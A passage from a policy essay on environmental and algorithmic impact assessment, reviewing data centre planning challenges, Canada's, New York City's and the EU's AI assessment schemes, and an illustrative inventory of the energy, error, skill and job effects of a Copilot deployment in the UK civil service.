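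On 7 December 2026 Foxglove and Global Action Plan announced a second challenge, to Central Bedfordshire Council's approval of a data centre near Houghton Regis. Business Quarter's *Data centre planning faces emissions challenge* (2026) confirms that the council approved it without requiring a formal EIA. The campaigners allege that the site is for Amazon, that it would cause 117,000 tonnes of carbon emissions, and that the council did not treat those emissions as a major factor. They also allege that the developer misled the council about cooling, which left the water use unclear. At that point the groups had written to the council and the developer, and McGregor says that they will go to court if the replies are inadequate.

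The two groups also want every data centre developer to carry out a full EIA. Global Action Plan's *Landmark data centre case sets precedent for binding environmental protections* also calls for a national framework for cumulative effects, to test whether all the planned centres fit within carbon budgets and local water supplies. Even a good EIA for every data centre would not show how many centres the country can supply with low-carbon electricity.

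Irish decisions on data centres in autumn 2026 were mixed. In September, a data centre planned for County Mayo lost its permission over climate concerns (The Irish Times, *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned*, 2026). The American company behind it had chosen Mayo because electricity was scarce around Dublin. In October, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal against a data centre near Ennis that had received permission in 2024 (The Irish Times, *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis*, 2026).

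### Exemptions and gas turbines in the United States

NEPA covers federal actions, so a company that builds a data centre on private land with its own money may never trigger it. The law applies if the project needs federal land, federal funding or certain federal permits. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to speed up reviews for some of these projects, including data centres that need more than 100 MW of new power. The order tells agencies to use existing categorical exclusions and create new ones, and to presume that federal financial assistance does not trigger NEPA if it pays for less than half of a project.

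The president cannot repeal NEPA by order, and opponents can still ask a court to strike down an exclusion that an agency has applied wrongly. But since *Seven County*, judges have had to give agencies more room in deciding what to study. The White House council has also withdrawn the NEPA regulations that applied to all agencies, so each agency now relies on its own procedures. In late 2026, a large American data centre could therefore receive much less environmental scrutiny than NEPA's age and reputation might suggest.

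On-site gas turbines have led to disputes where a narrower permit took the place of an EIA. xAI, the AI company founded by Elon Musk, opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024 and installed gas turbines because the local grid could not supply enough power quickly. The county health department at first treated them as temporary equipment that needed no air permit. Environmental lawyers disagreed, and residents of nearby, mostly Black neighbourhoods objected to the pollution. In July 2025 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines, to run until January 2027. The dispute then spread to Southaven, just across the border in Mississippi, where xAI had installed more turbines. In early 2026 the civil rights organisation NAACP gave notice that it intended to sue over them.

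An air permit can set enforceable limits on nitrogen oxides and other pollutants, which an EIA alone cannot do. But the permit does not require anyone to compare the turbines with waiting for a grid connection, or to assess their emissions together with the data centre's water use and noise. Congress exempted actions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974, so a federal air permit would not have triggered a wider assessment either.

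In Britain the same issue is still a political campaign. In December 2026 Foxglove was asking the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to rule out new gas power stations for data centres. If developers build them anyway, *Finch* will make it hard to argue that the emissions from burning the gas fall outside the assessment, whether the power station is on the data centre's site or is next door and serves only that data centre.

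### Weaknesses that an AI inventory would inherit

The conflict of interest would carry over most directly to an inventory of AI side effects. The supplier of the housing chatbot knows how the model works and has the usage data, so the housing office would probably ask it to fill in much of the inventory. The supplier could describe the loss of telephone staff as "not significant" because the office plans to retrain them, just as a developer can rely on untested mitigation.

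Vague predictions would also be tempting, because one like "Some tenants may prefer to speak to a person" can hardly turn out to be wrong. The office could check a more specific prediction, such as "Fewer than 5% of tenants will give up without an answer in the first six months", with chat logs and a short survey. Software has an advantage over a dam here, because collecting data on its use is cheap and the office can switch the chatbot off if the results are bad.

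Cumulative effects would be at least as hard to handle for AI deployments as they are for rivers. Each housing office may correctly conclude that closing its own counter affects few people, but no office would have a reason to assess the combined effect of many closures, or the power to prevent it.

EIA's strongest defence, a challenge in court, would not automatically extend to AI deployments. Foxglove could ask a court to annul a data centre's permission, but the housing office's chatbot needs no permission, so a poor inventory might have no legal consequence unless another law or the contract provided one. The supplier could also replace the underlying model a month after the assessment, and unless the contract required a new assessment, the tenants would be using a system nobody had assessed.

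## What happened when impact assessment was applied to algorithms?

Planning law covers a data centre but not the chatbot that runs in it, so an assessment of the chatbot needs separate rules. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a report for the AI Now Institute, proposed such rules for public agencies, drawing on environmental, privacy and human rights assessments. Under the proposal, an agency would tell the public before it bought an automated decision system and publish its own assessment of the system's likely effects on fairness and bias. Residents could comment, outside researchers could examine the system before and after launch, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment.

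The proposal included most of the features that make EIA useful to a project's opponents. Governments that later adopted the idea kept the self-assessment but usually left out the public comments and the right of challenge.

### The gap between impacts and harm

Metcalf, Moss and colleagues compared several kinds of impact assessment in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021) and argued that assessors partly create the impacts they report. They concluded that an "impact" is a measure that stands in for harm and may diverge from it. For example, an environmental impact assessment may record the pollutants in a river without recording how much less people enjoy the river or how many fall ill.

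Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) uses hiring to illustrate the difference between an impact and a harm. The impact might be a difference in an algorithm's error rates for men and women, while the harm is unfair exclusion from a job. An employer could equalise the error rates and still turn away good applicants of both sexes because of gaps in their employment history.

LCA also relies on proxy measures, but the link between emissions and warming is well established, while the link between an error rate and a damaged career varies by employer. Metcalf and colleagues therefore want assessors to choose measures that track the actual harms as closely as possible, and to agree on those measures with the people who might be harmed.

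They also argue that an assessment makes nobody accountable unless someone else can judge it and demand changes. In EIA, a developer submits its statement to a separate authority. A company that commissions a human rights assessment of itself usually decides alone how to respond to the findings, although bad publicity may pressure it.

Data & Society identifies ten components that all impact assessments share: the source of legitimacy, the parties who report and judge, the event that triggers the assessment, its time frame, public access, public consultation, method, assessors, impacts, and redress for harm. The report found that none of the algorithmic schemes then proposed or adopted dealt adequately with all ten. It also points out that technical tests miss some side effects. For example, facial recognition may discourage people from attending a protest even if it is accurate, and an accuracy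 test would not reveal this.

Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) claim in *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* that AI documentation took on the limits of American environmental impact statements without their strengths. Agencies looked at effects piecemeal and often used the statements to justify projects. The statements' main strength was that agencies had to answer the public's comments, and one statement from 2020 dealt with about 59,000 of them. AI developers have no such duty when they publish a model card, which is a short summary of how a model performs.

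Mehta and colleagues also object that the documents describe a system at only one moment. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot from Meta, combined several models and used feedback from its users, so a separate card for each model would explain little about how the whole system behaved. By contrast, assessments in Canada and China describe effects without the design choices that might cause them. Two researchers examined what the Chinese platform Weibo had disclosed about the algorithm behind its "hot search" list and found it so general that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could have guessed it. Mehta and colleagues favour documents in which developers state what a system is meant to optimise and log every later change.

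They conclude from a single completed questionnaire that Canada's assessment may work mainly as a "bureaucratic rubber stamp". The official reviews and published assessments are better evidence.

### How Canada's assessment works

Since April 2019, the Treasury Board's directive on automated decisions has required Canada's federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for systems that make or support administrative decisions. These are decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as eligibility for a benefit. A federal department running the housing chatbot would probably not need an assessment while the chatbot only answered questions, but it would need one if the chatbot started ranking tenants for rehousing.

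The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is an online questionnaire that departments fill in at the start of the design phase and again shortly before launch. In May 2026 it had 106 questions. The 65 questions on risk add points to a raw impact score, and the 41 on mitigation produce a separate score.

| Section | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
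| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

If the mitigation score reaches 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. It then expresses the result as a percentage of 169. A score of up to 25% is level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is level II (moderate), up to 75% is level III (high) and anything above that is level IV (very high).

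Because of the deduction, a single mitigation point can change a system's impact level. Suppose a system has a raw score of 98 (58%), which puts it at level III. With 61 mitigation points it stays there, but with 62 its score falls to 83.3 (49%) and it drops to level II.

The score reflects how a system is built and what data it uses at least as much as its consequences for people. The section on data carries more points than the section on impact. A system with the worst possible answers about its impact and no points elsewhere would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and count as moderate, though no real system would have that profile.

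Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know an answer should choose the lowest-scoring option. This is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score earns no deduction. It is incautious for risk questions, because a department that has never studied an effect gets a lower score than one that studied it and found a problem.

The level determines the department's duties. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, in its 2023 text, includes these:

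| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and a description of the system | Notice and a description of the system |
| Final decision by a human | Not required | Not required | Required | Required |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Courses | Recurring courses, with proof of completion |
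| Approval | None | None | Deputy head, the department's top official | Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

In the example above, the extra mitigation point would remove the requirements for a human decision and the deputy head's approval. At every level, the department must publish the assessment before launch, monitor outcomes, tell people how to challenge a decision, and update the assessment on a schedule and whenever the system's function or scope changes.

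### What reviews of Canada's assessment found

Few assessments appeared in the early years. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*, published by Research Money, cited a newspaper report that departments had submitted only one, which came from the Treasury Board itself. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, members of the team responsible for the policy, counted five in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*. Their explanations were that the directive applied only to systems developed or procured after April 2020, that the pandemic had diverted staff, and that some departments may not have known about the directive. By 2024 the number had reached 18, according to The Conversation's *The federal government’s proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*.

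In November 2025 the government published a register of 409 AI systems in 42 institutions. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. The register doesn't show which systems needed an assessment and didn't get one. Dividing 18 by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the figures come from different years and the register includes early projects and tools that make no decisions about people.

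Das and colleagues also found that departments described their systems' technical capabilities and efficiency but wrote little about how much discretion staff keep, what training they need or how they deal with uncertain outputs. The study covers the register's text and not daily practice, so the training may well exist. But readers would learn almost nothing from the register about whether the systems were eroding staff skills.

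The assessments vary in quality. One published in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* concerns a model that ranks employment insurance cases so that officers can first handle those that matter most to claimants. The department had to explain how it would keep the system confined to the needs it was built for. It began its answer by promising to follow the Treasury Board's guidelines strictly, which adds nothing because answering the question is already part of following them.

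Even so, some people rely on the assessments. For William Tao, an immigration lawyer in British Columbia, they are the main public source of information about the automated systems of Canada's immigration department, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* reports that this department produced nearly half of the published assessments. Lawyers in other fields have therefore had much less to work with.

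Bitar and colleagues found several gaps in the directive. Departments had to get an expert review of riskier systems but did not have to publish anything about the review or finish it before launch. The directive also excluded systems that affect the government's own employees, including hiring systems. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that amendments in 2023 closed these gaps.

The expert review still shares a weakness with EIA. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025), the department selects the reviewers, may pay them, and can publish a summary instead of the full review. The guide advises departments to choose outsiders and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. The reviewers' recommendations are not binding.

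Enforcement was mild, and by the third review the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had disciplined nobody under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and sign a report confirming compliance. It also proposed that departments record complaints, "unexpected impacts" and cases where staff overrode the system, then use these records to correct problems. The records would be close to a running inventory of side effects. The government amended the directive in 2025, and its current guidance requires departments to approve their assessments.

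The duty to have a human make the final decision is harder to evaluate. Bitar and colleagues point out that people tend to treat a computer's output as objective, so an officer who can overrule a recommendation may rarely do so. Counting overrides would help show whether the safeguard works, though a low count could also mean the system is accurate.

### New York City's law on hiring tools

New York City chose a much narrower assessment. Under Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor check the tool for racial and gender bias every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

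The audits mainly report the ratio between the rates at which a tool selects different groups. If the tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 30 / 40 = 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found that only 18 (5%) had posted an audit and 13 (3%) a notice to applicants. Nearly all of the audits showed ratios above 0.8.

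The low numbers do not prove that employers were breaking the law. The law applies only if the employer relies solely on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers can therefore use the same software and have different duties. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, had no duty to publish or doesn't use such a tool, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

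The good ratios are just as ambiguous. Auditors may have found few biased tools, or employers with bad results may have kept them private. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for one continuous violation over a year. A discrimination lawsuit can cost far more, so an employer with a poor result might reasonably keep it private and risk the fine.

Auditors from the office of the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, later examined enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and found reason to suspect at least some of the silence. The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The state auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance at the same companies, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide. The department had relied on complaints, which applicants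 have no reason to make if they don't know that software rejected them. *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a vendor's article, reports that the department received only two complaints in two years.

The audit, published in December 2025, found enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The comptroller's office has also criticised the city's oversight of its own AI. City & State (2026) reports that an audit published in August found that risk assessment was still voluntary and that the city relied on its agencies to report which tools they use.

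The law may have changed behaviour in ways an audit count would miss. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes employers becoming more cautious about such tools. Some may have stopped using them, while others may only have changed how they describe a recruiter's role. The ratio also covers only a small part of what a hiring tool does, and would not show whether recruiters had stopped reading applications or applicants had begun writing them for software.

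### Article 27 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act includes a broader assessment that is not yet compulsory. Article 27 will require certain organisations to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk AI system. It applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It exempts AI systems used as safety components in critical infrastructure, such as the water supply.

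The organisation must describe:

- how, for how long and how often it will use the system
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect, and the specific harms they could suffer
- how humans will oversee the system
- what it will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain

It then sends the results to the national authority that supervises AI products. It does not need the authority's approval to start, and Article 27 itself does not require it to consult the people affected. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, where the section for policing and migration systems is closed to the public.

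A European housing office would probably not have to assess a chatbot that only answers questions about rent and repairs, because the Act would not class it as high-risk. It would have to do an assessment if it used AI to decide who qualifies for housing assistance. This boundary is much like Canada's, and it leaves out ordinary office tools even if they change how thousands of tenants get help.

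Article 27 was due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed its duties to 2 December 2027. Evidence on how well the compulsory assessments work is therefore unlikely before 2028. The amendment also sets a later date, August 2028, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

After Dutch pilots of a similar assessment, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) recommended that public bodies share their work, especially when several municipalities use the same algorithm. It also recommended that the government clarify how the assessment relates to the many others that public bodies already have to do. Sharing would save money, but a municipality that copied its neighbour's assessment could miss differences in its own population or services.

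In *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025), the Spanish consumer federation CECU calls for stronger rules, with ways to challenge an assessment's results, authorities that act before harm occurs, and money for public participation. AI Now called for similar measures in its 2018 report.

### Colorado, federal agencies and an international standard

Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI in 2024. It would have made companies assess the systems they use for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing, at least once a year and after substantial changes. Legislators postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one due to apply from January 2027. The new law relies on notices, explanations and human review, and no longer requires impact assessments. Because the original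 law never took effect, Colorado will provide no evidence on whether annual assessments by private companies work.

American federal agencies must still assess some of their AI. The White House budget office introduced the duty in 2024, and a replacement memorandum in April 2025 kept it for "high-impact" systems, with a deadline of April 2026. An agency must test such a system before use, estimate its benefits and its effects on privacy and civil rights, and have someone who did not develop the system review the assessment. If the system doesn't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies do not have to publish the assessments in full, so outsiders cannot readily check how often a review changed a system.

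ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard published in 2025, gives any organisation guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on individuals, groups and society. It covers when to do an assessment, who should take part and approve it, what to document, and when to repeat it. It includes benefits and harms from both intended use and foreseeable misuse, which makes it a better starting point for an inventory of side effects than a bias audit. However, it contains recommendations instead of requirements, and it provides no common units or factors like those of LCA.

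### Which features led to changes?

The three schemes with the most detailed rules differ in who assesses a system and who can stop it.

| | Canada | New York City | EU, Article 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | The department | An auditor the employer hires | The organisation using the system |
| Publication | Full assessment | Audit results | Summary, for public authorities |
| Outside review before use | From level II | The audit itself | Not required |
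| Power to refuse | Officials or ministers, from level III | None, since there is no pass mark | No prior approval |
| Repetition | On a schedule and after changes | Every year | When the facts change |

**Publication** has helped outsiders, such as the immigration lawyer, to understand systems, but there is little evidence that it led to changes in them. New York's experience suggests that it can backfire if employers choose whether to publish, because those with the worst results have the most to lose. Consumer Reports' *New Research* adds that job seekers cannot be expected to find or use the documents. A central register where employers had to either file an audit or declare why they didn't need one would make it easier to tell why an employer had published nothing.

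Outside review has a better record at finding problems. The state auditors found far more possible violations than the city had, although they checked compliance with the law, not the software's effects. They also had legal powers that the student investigators lacked. A reviewer whom a department selects and pays is in a weaker position.

Amsterdam developed a system called Smart Check to select welfare applications for fraud investigation. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, and *MIT Technology Review* described the project in 2025. The city tested the model for bias, adjusted it, and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, which opposed it. In a 2023 trial on real applications, the model showed new biases and did no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it. The earlier tests alone would not have prevented its deployment. The outcome depended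 on a repeated test under real conditions and on officials' willingness to give up a project they had paid for, but we can't tell from one case which mattered more.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, tried to build a power of refusal into the impact assessment procedure. Its *Realising the potential of algorithmic accountability mechanisms* draws on a trial with the NHS AI Lab, then part of England's health service. Developers who wanted access to a national collection of medical images would first submit an impact assessment to a committee, which could turn them down. The committee has leverage without a new law because the developers need the data. A housing office has similar leverage over a chatbot supplier until the office signs the contract.

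The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research on impact assessments of all kinds, found that officials often start them late and do the minimum. A late assessment of an AI system may change little more than the wording of a notice.

No study has yet compared similar algorithmic systems with and without an impact assessment, so the effect of any one feature remains uncertain. Counts of published assessments, like EIA's approval rate, also leave out projects that departments dropped or redesigned because of an assessment. Canada could produce some of the missing evidence with little extra work, because its departments already complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch. They have to publish only the second version. If they published both, anyone could see which answers had changed and ask the department why.

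## What would an inventory of one deployment look like?

No organisation appears to have published an inventory that covers both the physical and social effects of a single AI deployment. The British government came close when it tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other office programs. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers time savings, errors and satisfaction. It also outlines a way to estimate the environmental impact, but the department had not finished that work and left out the results.

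The illustrative inventory below covers a writing and search assistant that 20,000 civil servants use for a year. It draws on the British trials where they provide evidence.

### What the Copilot trials found

The largest trial ran from 30 September to 31 December 2024 and gave licences to 20,000 staff in 12 organisations. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) draws on usage data from 14,500 people, five focus groups and 7,115 survey responses. Respondents estimated that Copilot saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. About 17% noticed no clear saving, and 82% said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot.

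The 26-minute figure is rough. Respondents ticked a time band, such as "more than an hour", and the service averaged the midpoints, counting the top band as 60 minutes. There was no comparison group, and keen users may have been more likely to respond. The service also could not tell how people spent the time they saved.

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organisations, studied its own 1,000 licence holders more closely. About 70% had volunteered, and the department chose the rest at random. In November, 300 of them kept a usable diary for a week, recording how long each task took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. The evaluators counted time as lost if nobody used the output, or if the person did the task only because they had Copilot.

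| Task | Hours saved per task, as reported | After both adjustments |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Summarising meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.6 |

The extra tasks are a rebound effect. Some may have been worth doing, so counting all of them as lost time probably makes the adjusted savings too low.

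Eleven people also did set tasks while a researcher watched. Copilot users summarised two reports more accurately than non-users, and took under 13 minutes compared with almost 42. They were slower and less accurate at analysing a spreadsheet. With only two or three people in each group, differences in skill could explain either result. The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, although it had collected little data on this.

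A third evaluation, the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026), compared survey responses from 1,716 staff with a licence and 2,535 without one, and estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Staff had obtained licences by volunteering or being nominated, so the groups differed from the start. The estimate was 11 minutes until the analysts adjusted for interest in AI, so it depends heavily on the statistical model. The 19-minute figure is also the average of separate estimates for eight tasks, which add up to 155 minutes, so it is hard to interpret as one person's total daily saving.

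### Goal, functional unit, boundary and baseline

An LCA begins with four choices. For the illustration they are:

- **Goal:** to inform a department's managers and staff about what the assistant does besides helping with writing and searching, because the trials concentrated on those intended benefits.
- **Functional unit:** the writing and searching that 20,000 civil servants do in a year, to the standard their managers normally accept. The unit is finished work, so an assistant that needs five prompts to produce a usable briefing does not look more productive than one that needs two.
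- **System boundary:** the data centres that answer the prompts, the manufacture of their hardware, the staff, and the members of the public who receive their work. Staff laptops are outside because the department would own them anyway.
- **Baseline:** the same staff with ordinary office software and no AI assistant, because that is the closest match to the trials' evidence.

Watershed, a company that sells carbon-accounting software, proposes measuring kilograms of CO2 equivalent per million tokens instead. Companies already track tokens to control their spending, so the data are easy to get. However, if a system starts processing more tokens for each briefing, its emissions per briefing may rise while its emissions per token look unchanged.

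The baseline is already becoming unrealistic. The Department for Work and Pensions gave all its staff a free version of Copilot in April 2025. An office that buys the full version today should therefore compare it with the free one, and would then attribute smaller benefits and burdens to the purchase.

The baseline also matters for electricity. A laptop that draws 30 W uses 13 Wh in 26 minutes, which comes to 57 MWh a year for 20,000 people. But 89% of the users at the Department for Work and Pensions who saved time said they used that time for other work, so their laptops presumably stayed on. An analyst who counted the 57 MWh as a saving anyway might conclude that the assistant saves several times the electricity it uses.

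### Electricity, water, emissions and metals

Ten prompts a day for 220 working days come to 44 million prompts a year. The table multiplies this number by Google's figures for a median prompt in 2025 and Mistral's for a 400-token answer.

| | At Google's rates | At Mistral's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 10.6 MWh | Not published |
| Water | 11 m³ | 1,980 m³ |
| Emissions | 1.5 tonnes CO2 equivalent | 50 tonnes CO2 equivalent |
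| Depletion of metals and minerals | Not published | 7 kg antimony equivalent |

The electricity is about what four British homes use in a year. The last row uses the metal antimony as a common unit for scarce resources. By Mistral AI's conversion, 7 kg is equivalent to mining about 3 kg of gold. The two companies count different parts of the supply chain, so the wide range for water does not mean that switching supplier would save 1,969 cubic metres.

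Ten prompts a day is a high assumption. The Department for Business and Trade recorded an average of 72 Copilot actions per user over 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, 20,000 people would perform 5 million actions a year, and every figure in the table would fall by almost 90%. Use has probably grown since 2024 as staff have got used to such tools, but a department should replace this assumption with data from its own logs as soon as it can.

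Neither Google nor Mistral supplies Copilot. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates of the energy used by AI tasks and found that only Google, OpenAI and Mistral had disclosed figures for a single query. The closest substitute for a Copilot figure comes from researchers at Microsoft. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) estimates a median of 0.31 Wh per query for very large models, which is near Google's 0.24 Wh. But it also estimates that a billion queries would use 0.7 GWh, an average of 0.7 Wh each. Using Google's median therefore probably makes the total for the civil servants too low.

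Office work also involves long texts. Summaries of meetings, emails and research made up 30% of the tasks in the Department for Business and Trade's diaries. Bahi estimates that a short chat answer uses 0.34 Wh and that a chat about a document of about 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a transcript of an hour-long meeting, uses 2.9 Wh. If 30% of the prompts involved texts of that length, the year's total would be 49 MWh.

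The department's planned method would probably have missed this. It would have combined the department's usage data with energy factors from a 2024 study by Luccioni and colleagues, which tested older and mostly much smaller models. In Bahi's database, that study's figure for a summary is 0.055 Wh, about a fiftieth of the figure for a chat over a long document.

### What happens if staff use agents

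Microsoft added agents to Copilot during the 2024 trial, too late for the Government Digital Service to study them. An agent may call its model dozens of times to complete one request, so a few agent tasks can account for most of the total electricity use.

Bahi's estimate for a task delegated to an agent is 150 Wh, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. It is based on one person's use of a coding agent. In *The real energy use of agentic AI*, published by Skeptical Science in August 2026, the climate researcher Zeke Hausfather analysed eight weeks of his own logs. His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls, which processed 3.2 billion tokens. About 96% of these tokens were text that the agent had already processed. The token counts are exact, but no supplier has published the energy needed to reprocess a token, so Hausfather assumed that it was 10% of the energy for new text, with a range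 of 1% to 25%.

The next table shows how the assumptions change the electricity total.

| Assumption | MWh a year |
|---|---|
| 1.14 prompts a day, at Google's median | 1.2 |
| Ten a day, at Google's median | 10.6 |
| Ten a day, at the Microsoft researchers' average | 31 |
| Ten a day, with 30% involving long texts | 49 |
| Ten a day at Google's median, but 1% are agent tasks | 76 (range 37–138) |

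In the last row, the agent tasks alone use 66 MWh. Each task uses 150 Wh, so one agent task for every 625 chat prompts, or about one per civil servant every three months, is enough to double the total.

Hausfather is a heavy user who analyses large datasets, so an agent that books meetings would probably need less energy. Another programmer, Simon Couch, estimates that a median coding session uses 41 Wh. Even at that rate, the 440,000 agent tasks would use 18 MWh, more than all the chat prompts. The range remains wide because, as *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026) notes, researchers have barely studied how much energy agents use.

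As with the housing chatbot, a fair comparison is between finished tasks. Panigrahy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *Energy per Successful Goal*, ran 11,621 tasks on eight models, and divided all the energy used, including failed attempts, by the number of correct results. They compared an agent with a single call to the same model:

energy ratio per success = (agent's energy per task / single call's energy per task) × (single call's success rate / agent's success rate)

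An agent that uses ten times the energy of a single call can use less energy per correct result only where the single call fails more than 90% of the time. In 41 of 45 comparisons, the agent used more energy per correct result, up to 51 times as much. The other four involved calculations that the single call usually got wrong and the agent passed to a calculator, and there the agent used as little as 4% of the single call's energy per correct result. The models tested fit on a single machine, so the ratios may not apply to Copilot, but the method does. A department could record the energy of every attempt and divide the total by the number of documents that staff used.

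### Errors and checking

A false statement in a draft can reach the public if staff miss it, so the inventory needs a separate entry for such malfunctions. In the Department for Business and Trade's diaries, 22% of respondents said they had encountered false or misleading information presented as fact, and 43% said they had not. These figures are not error rates, because people report only the errors they recognise. Nobody traced errors into letters or published guidance. If one prompt in 1,000 led to an error that staff missed, there would be 44,000 missed errors a year.

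People also make mistakes without AI, so the department could have specialists check a random sample of documents every month and compare the errors in those written with and without the assistant. This would require knowing which documents were written with it. The department's rules require a disclaimer on work done with AI. None of the people interviewed mentioned the disclaimer, but some added it during the observed tasks.

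The evidence on checking time is mixed. Users spent less time checking than they would have without Copilot on 51% of the emails they recorded, but more on 30% of presentations and 29% of code reviews. Some interviewees admitted that they didn't thoroughly check work they kept to themselves, so less checking time is not necessarily an improvement. At the Department for Work and Pensions, a few users said that checking had sometimes cancelled out the time saved.

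No trial reported how many minutes people spent checking, but even one minute per prompt would take 733,000 hours a year, the working time of about 450 full-time staff. The 26-minute saving may already account for this time, but the survey results do not show whether respondents deducted it. A one-week diary every quarter would provide the missing figure if it had separate entries for checking and for tasks that people would not otherwise have done.

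### Skills and junior jobs

The trials lasted at most six months and did not test anyone's skills. Some users worried about dependency, and one at the Department for Business and Trade had seen colleagues in an earlier job use AI as "more of a crutch than a tool".

Better evidence comes from other occupations. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. In examinations done without the AI, the doctors found growths 28.4% of the time before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67%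 for those without one.

The doctors may have lost a skill, while many of the programmers never fully learned a new one. A department should therefore test experienced and new staff separately. It could ask a few hundred people to write a short briefing without AI before the deployment and again a year later, and give the same test to a similar group without AI licences.

The evidence on junior jobs is conflicting. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) linked surveys of Danish workers to official records and found no significant effect of chatbots on earnings or hours. The studies cover different countries and groups, so both may be right. Neither shows what would happen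 in a civil service, where ministers and budgets largely determine recruitment.

If all 20,000 people really saved 26 minutes a day, the total would equal the working time of about 1,170 full-time staff. Managers could use each saved hour either for better work or to cut posts, so an inventory should not count the same hour as both a gain in capacity and a saving in salaries. The work of junior staff could change even if their numbers did not. One user at the Department for Work and Pensions was pleased not to have to ask colleagues for help, which saves time but may also remove a way for new staff to learn. The department could monitor entry-level recruitment and the share of first drafts that junior staff write.

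### A benefit for disabled staff

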